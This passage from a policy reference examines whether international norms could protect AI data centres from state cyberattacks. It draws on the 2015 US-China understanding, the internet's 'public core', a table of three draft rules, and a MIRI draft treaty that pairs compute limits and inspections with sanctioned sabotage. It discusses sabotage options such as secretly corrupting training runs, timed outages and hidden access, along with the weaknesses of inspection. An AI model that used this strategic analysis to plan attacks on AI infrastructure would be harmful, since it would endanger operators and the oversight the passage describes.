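Several other things could explain the decline. Xi was bringing the military's hackers under central control and cracking down on officers who used state resources for private gain. Security companies had exposed Chinese operations in detail in 2013. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers, the first charges against foreign officials for commercial espionage. John Carlin, a former senior prosecutor, stressed that case when he explained the decline in MIT Technology Review's *The Decline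 in Chinese Cyberattacks*. In the weeks before the summit, newspapers reported that Washington was preparing sanctions. Because China made its promise under the threat of sanctions, the figures don't show how much each contributed. The promise may have mattered mainly because it let China retreat without admitting anything.

Nobody could say for certain whether the intrusions that continued broke China's promise, even though FireEye had observed them. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Three groups entered the networks of four firms connected with semiconductor manufacturing in April and May 2016, but FireEye did not see them take anything. Another group collected files about navigation software, which could have both military and commercial uses. At least one group had also replaced its exposed tools with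 ones that were harder to detect, so better concealment may explain part of the decline.

According to the US government, the restraint did not last. By December 2018, when prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers, the Justice Department was accusing China of violating the 2015 commitment.

This is moderately good evidence that a specific promise can accompany restraint for a few years if one side threatens serious consequences, but weaker evidence that governments would keep a promise not to attack AI data centres. Obama said the United States did not steal secrets for commercial gain, so Washington gave up nothing by making the 2015 promise. A promise about AI data centres would require both countries to give up an option that either might want.

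### The internet's public core

In a 2015 study for the Dutch government's scientific advisory council, the scholar Dennis Broeders argued for a different kind of protection, under which states should not interfere with the internet's "public core", the main protocols and systems that let any computer find and reach any other. In 2017 the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of former officials and specialists, turned this into a draft norm. Under the draft, states and others should not conduct or knowingly allow activity that "intentionally and substantially damages the general availability or integrity" of the core.

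The Paris Call, a French-led declaration, used the phrase in 2018, and the EU put it into its cybersecurity law in 2019. The UN took up the idea without the name in two 2021 reports, neither of which added a twelfth norm. In their report, the UN experts listed the technical infrastructure essential to the "general availability or integrity of the Internet" among the targets that worried them. The working group's report referred to endeavouring to ensure the internet's general availability and integrity.

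After six years, the internet's public core had become an example of infrastructure that existing norms should protect. Governments could name AI data centres as another example without writing a new norm or agreeing on a definition. But every government depends on the internet's routing and naming systems, while the largest AI data centres belong to companies from a handful of countries. Governments that fear being left behind by AI have less reason to want those sites protected.

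The public core proposal also shows what negotiators tend to leave out. It covers availability and integrity but not confidentiality, so a state may tap a cable as long as the traffic keeps flowing. The word "substantially" excludes small disruptions. It is hard to tell whether the proposal has restrained anyone, because states already had good reason not to break a system they use themselves.

### Three draft rules

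The table below, which is this reference's own analysis, applies three rules to four operations that a state might carry out in peacetime against a site used only for training AI. The first rule is norm 13(f) as it stands. The second is a flat ban, under which states should not use ICTs to damage, interrupt or corrupt the work of an AI data centre. The third gives the same protection only to sites that accept inspection and stay within declared limits, and leaves all other sites under norm 13(f) and existing law.

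| Operation | Norm 13(f) | Flat ban | Conditional ban | Who could tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly corrupting a training run | Probably not covered, since no equipment breaks and the public loses no service | Forbidden | Forbidden at sites that comply | Perhaps nobody, unless the developer repeats part of the run on separate machines |
| Stopping the site for three hours | Probably not covered, since the public loses no service | Forbidden, unless the text sets a minimum | Forbidden at sites that comply | The operator within minutes, though it may suspect an ordinary fault |
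| Wrecking the cooling or power equipment | Probably forbidden, if the state counts the site as critical and the norm protects sites without a public service | Forbidden | Forbidden at sites that comply | The operator at once; investigators may need weeks or years to name the attacker |
| Planting hidden access without damage | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, unless the drafters add it | Often nobody for years |

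Compared with norm 13(f), the flat ban adds most for corruption and brief outages. Wrecking equipment may well be unlawful already, so there the ban mainly removes doubts about definitions. Corruption is also the operation victims are least likely to detect, so much of what the ban adds would apply to cases where accusers have the least evidence.

It is hard to decide whether the norm should cover brief outages. A three-hour stop delays a 90-day training run by about 0.14 per cent, plus the time needed to repeat any work done since the last saved copy. If governments forbid outages this short, they will ignore most breaches, and sabotage will come to be tolerated. But a minimum length would encourage attackers to stay just below it. If the ban applied only to outages of a full day, a saboteur could stop the site for 23 hours every week and cut its running time by almost 14 per cent. A test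 based on the total delay would work better, though the victim would have to show that the same attacker caused all the outages.

None of the three rules covers hidden access, because forbidding it would also restrict spying. Drafters could more plausibly extend the conditional ban to such access, because a government whose inspectors visit a site has less need to hack it. In return for allowing inspections, a state could reasonably ask the inspecting government to promise to stay out of its control systems.

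### What a conditional ban would need

A conditional ban on attacking data centres could address the problem of the reckless project, since a developer that hid its work or exceeded the limits would lose the protection. This would work only if outsiders could check compliance. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain the development of advanced AI in ways that allow verification and independent audit.

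*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates counting a data centre's chips by their unique identifiers as highly feasible, and estimates that this check could be ready in less than a year. Joint monitoring of everything entering or leaving the site, as the United States and the Soviet Union arranged for missile factories, might take up to two years. Even an accurate chip count, however, would not show what the chips are computing.

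The most detailed model is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that also published a critique of MAIM. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Inspectors would monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025. They could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun declared calculations to check that the operator had described them honestly.

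Rerunning calculations could also detect some operations like Fast16, a use the draft does not mention. If an inspector repeated part of a training run on separate machines and got different numbers, the cause might be a dishonest operator or an outside saboteur. The check would miss corruption that both sets of machines shared, such as poisoned training data, and ordinary variations between chips can also cause small differences.

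The draft would remove protection from violators and also authorise attacks on them. A party with "credible evidence" that a state is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules could take necessary and proportionate "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage and military strikes. Other parties would promise not to treat these as aggression. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet among the precedents.

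The draft, though, sets several requirements that the Stuxnet attackers did not meet at Natanz. Except in emergencies, an attacker must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. At the start of the attack, or as soon as security permits, it must publish a statement identifying the target and the conditions for ending the attack, and it must stop once those conditions are met. An executive council reviews each action afterwards. An attacker that followed these rules could hardly keep a corruption secret for years, which is an advantage of the draft over both MAIM and the present norms.

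The draft also has serious weaknesses as a shield. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations to train as the limit permits. Every leading AI project would therefore have to shrink or lose its protection, and governments would probably insist on a much higher limit. The rules also apply to states that never joined. A party can consent in advance to sabotage on its own territory but not on theirs, so the draft justifies sabotage there as self-defence. That argument faces the same objection as MAIM's, because building a dangerous technology is not an armed attack.

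The inspection rules could make matters worse when one country suspects another of a violation. A surprise inspection of a suspected site would need consensus on the executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could apparently block an inspection of itself. The other would then have to judge the evidence alone, with sabotage already among its options, and the council would consider the case only after any attack.

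Inspection also creates technical risks. Inspectors would learn the layout of a data centre's cooling and networks, which a saboteur could use. Scher and colleagues propose confidentiality rules and less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. They also list chips that the council could switch off remotely, but accept that current monitoring technology probably has security flaws. A remote switch would be an obvious target for an attacker who wanted to shut down the whole site at once.

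### Proposals so far

No government is known to have proposed a norm specifically against attacking AI data centres, and no state backs any of the proposals in this section. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for their treaty.

Broader proposals are older. Microsoft called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" in 2017. In 2023 the German Council on Foreign Relations suggested that pairs of states declare they would not conduct cyber operations against selected critical infrastructure. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposed a treaty that would prohibit certain operations and require states to secure their infrastructure. Carnegie expected governments to resist the prohibitions and had more hope for the security requirements.

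The 2026 proposals that mention AI facilities mostly concern defence. TRENDS, a think tank in the United Arab Emirates, published its paper on 23 April, weeks after Iranian drones hit data centres there. TRENDS recommends that governments list AI data centres as critical infrastructure and that international bodies write security standards for them. It doesn't ask for a ban on attacks, but listing would have some of the same effect, because each government that publicly listed its AI data centres would strengthen its claim to protection under norm 13(f). A government could do this without waiting for a UN consensus. Doubts would remain about whether the norm covers sites that don't serve the public.

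On the same day, UNIDIR suggested the Global Mechanism as a place where governments and companies could discuss how to protect infrastructure that serves both armies and civilians, but it did not propose a rule. In July the digital rights group Access Now asked the mechanism to take up critical infrastructure and the security of AI systems, including their integrity and availability, according to CADE's *Access Now urges UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026). Access Now did not propose a rule on AI facilities either.

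Other proposals would keep data centres open to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks whether states should write red lines and a system of deterrence by sabotage into international agreements. It raises the possibility of banning data centres in bunkers or on submarines, so that no country could build advanced AI out of its rivals' sight and reach. Like the conditional ban, this would have states give up secrecy.

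American policy advice has also moved towards intervention. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that American officials rehearse the circumstances in which the United States would intervene to keep China from building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks), and prepare to steal the technology if China builds it first. It also urges talks with China, and notes that the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for more.

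The US-China channel is more likely to produce a promise about AI data centres than the Global Mechanism, where any member can block a text. Similar talks produced the 2015 understanding, but China then had American sanctions to avoid, and Washington had nothing to give up. This time each government would be asking the other to renounce an operation that both may be preparing.
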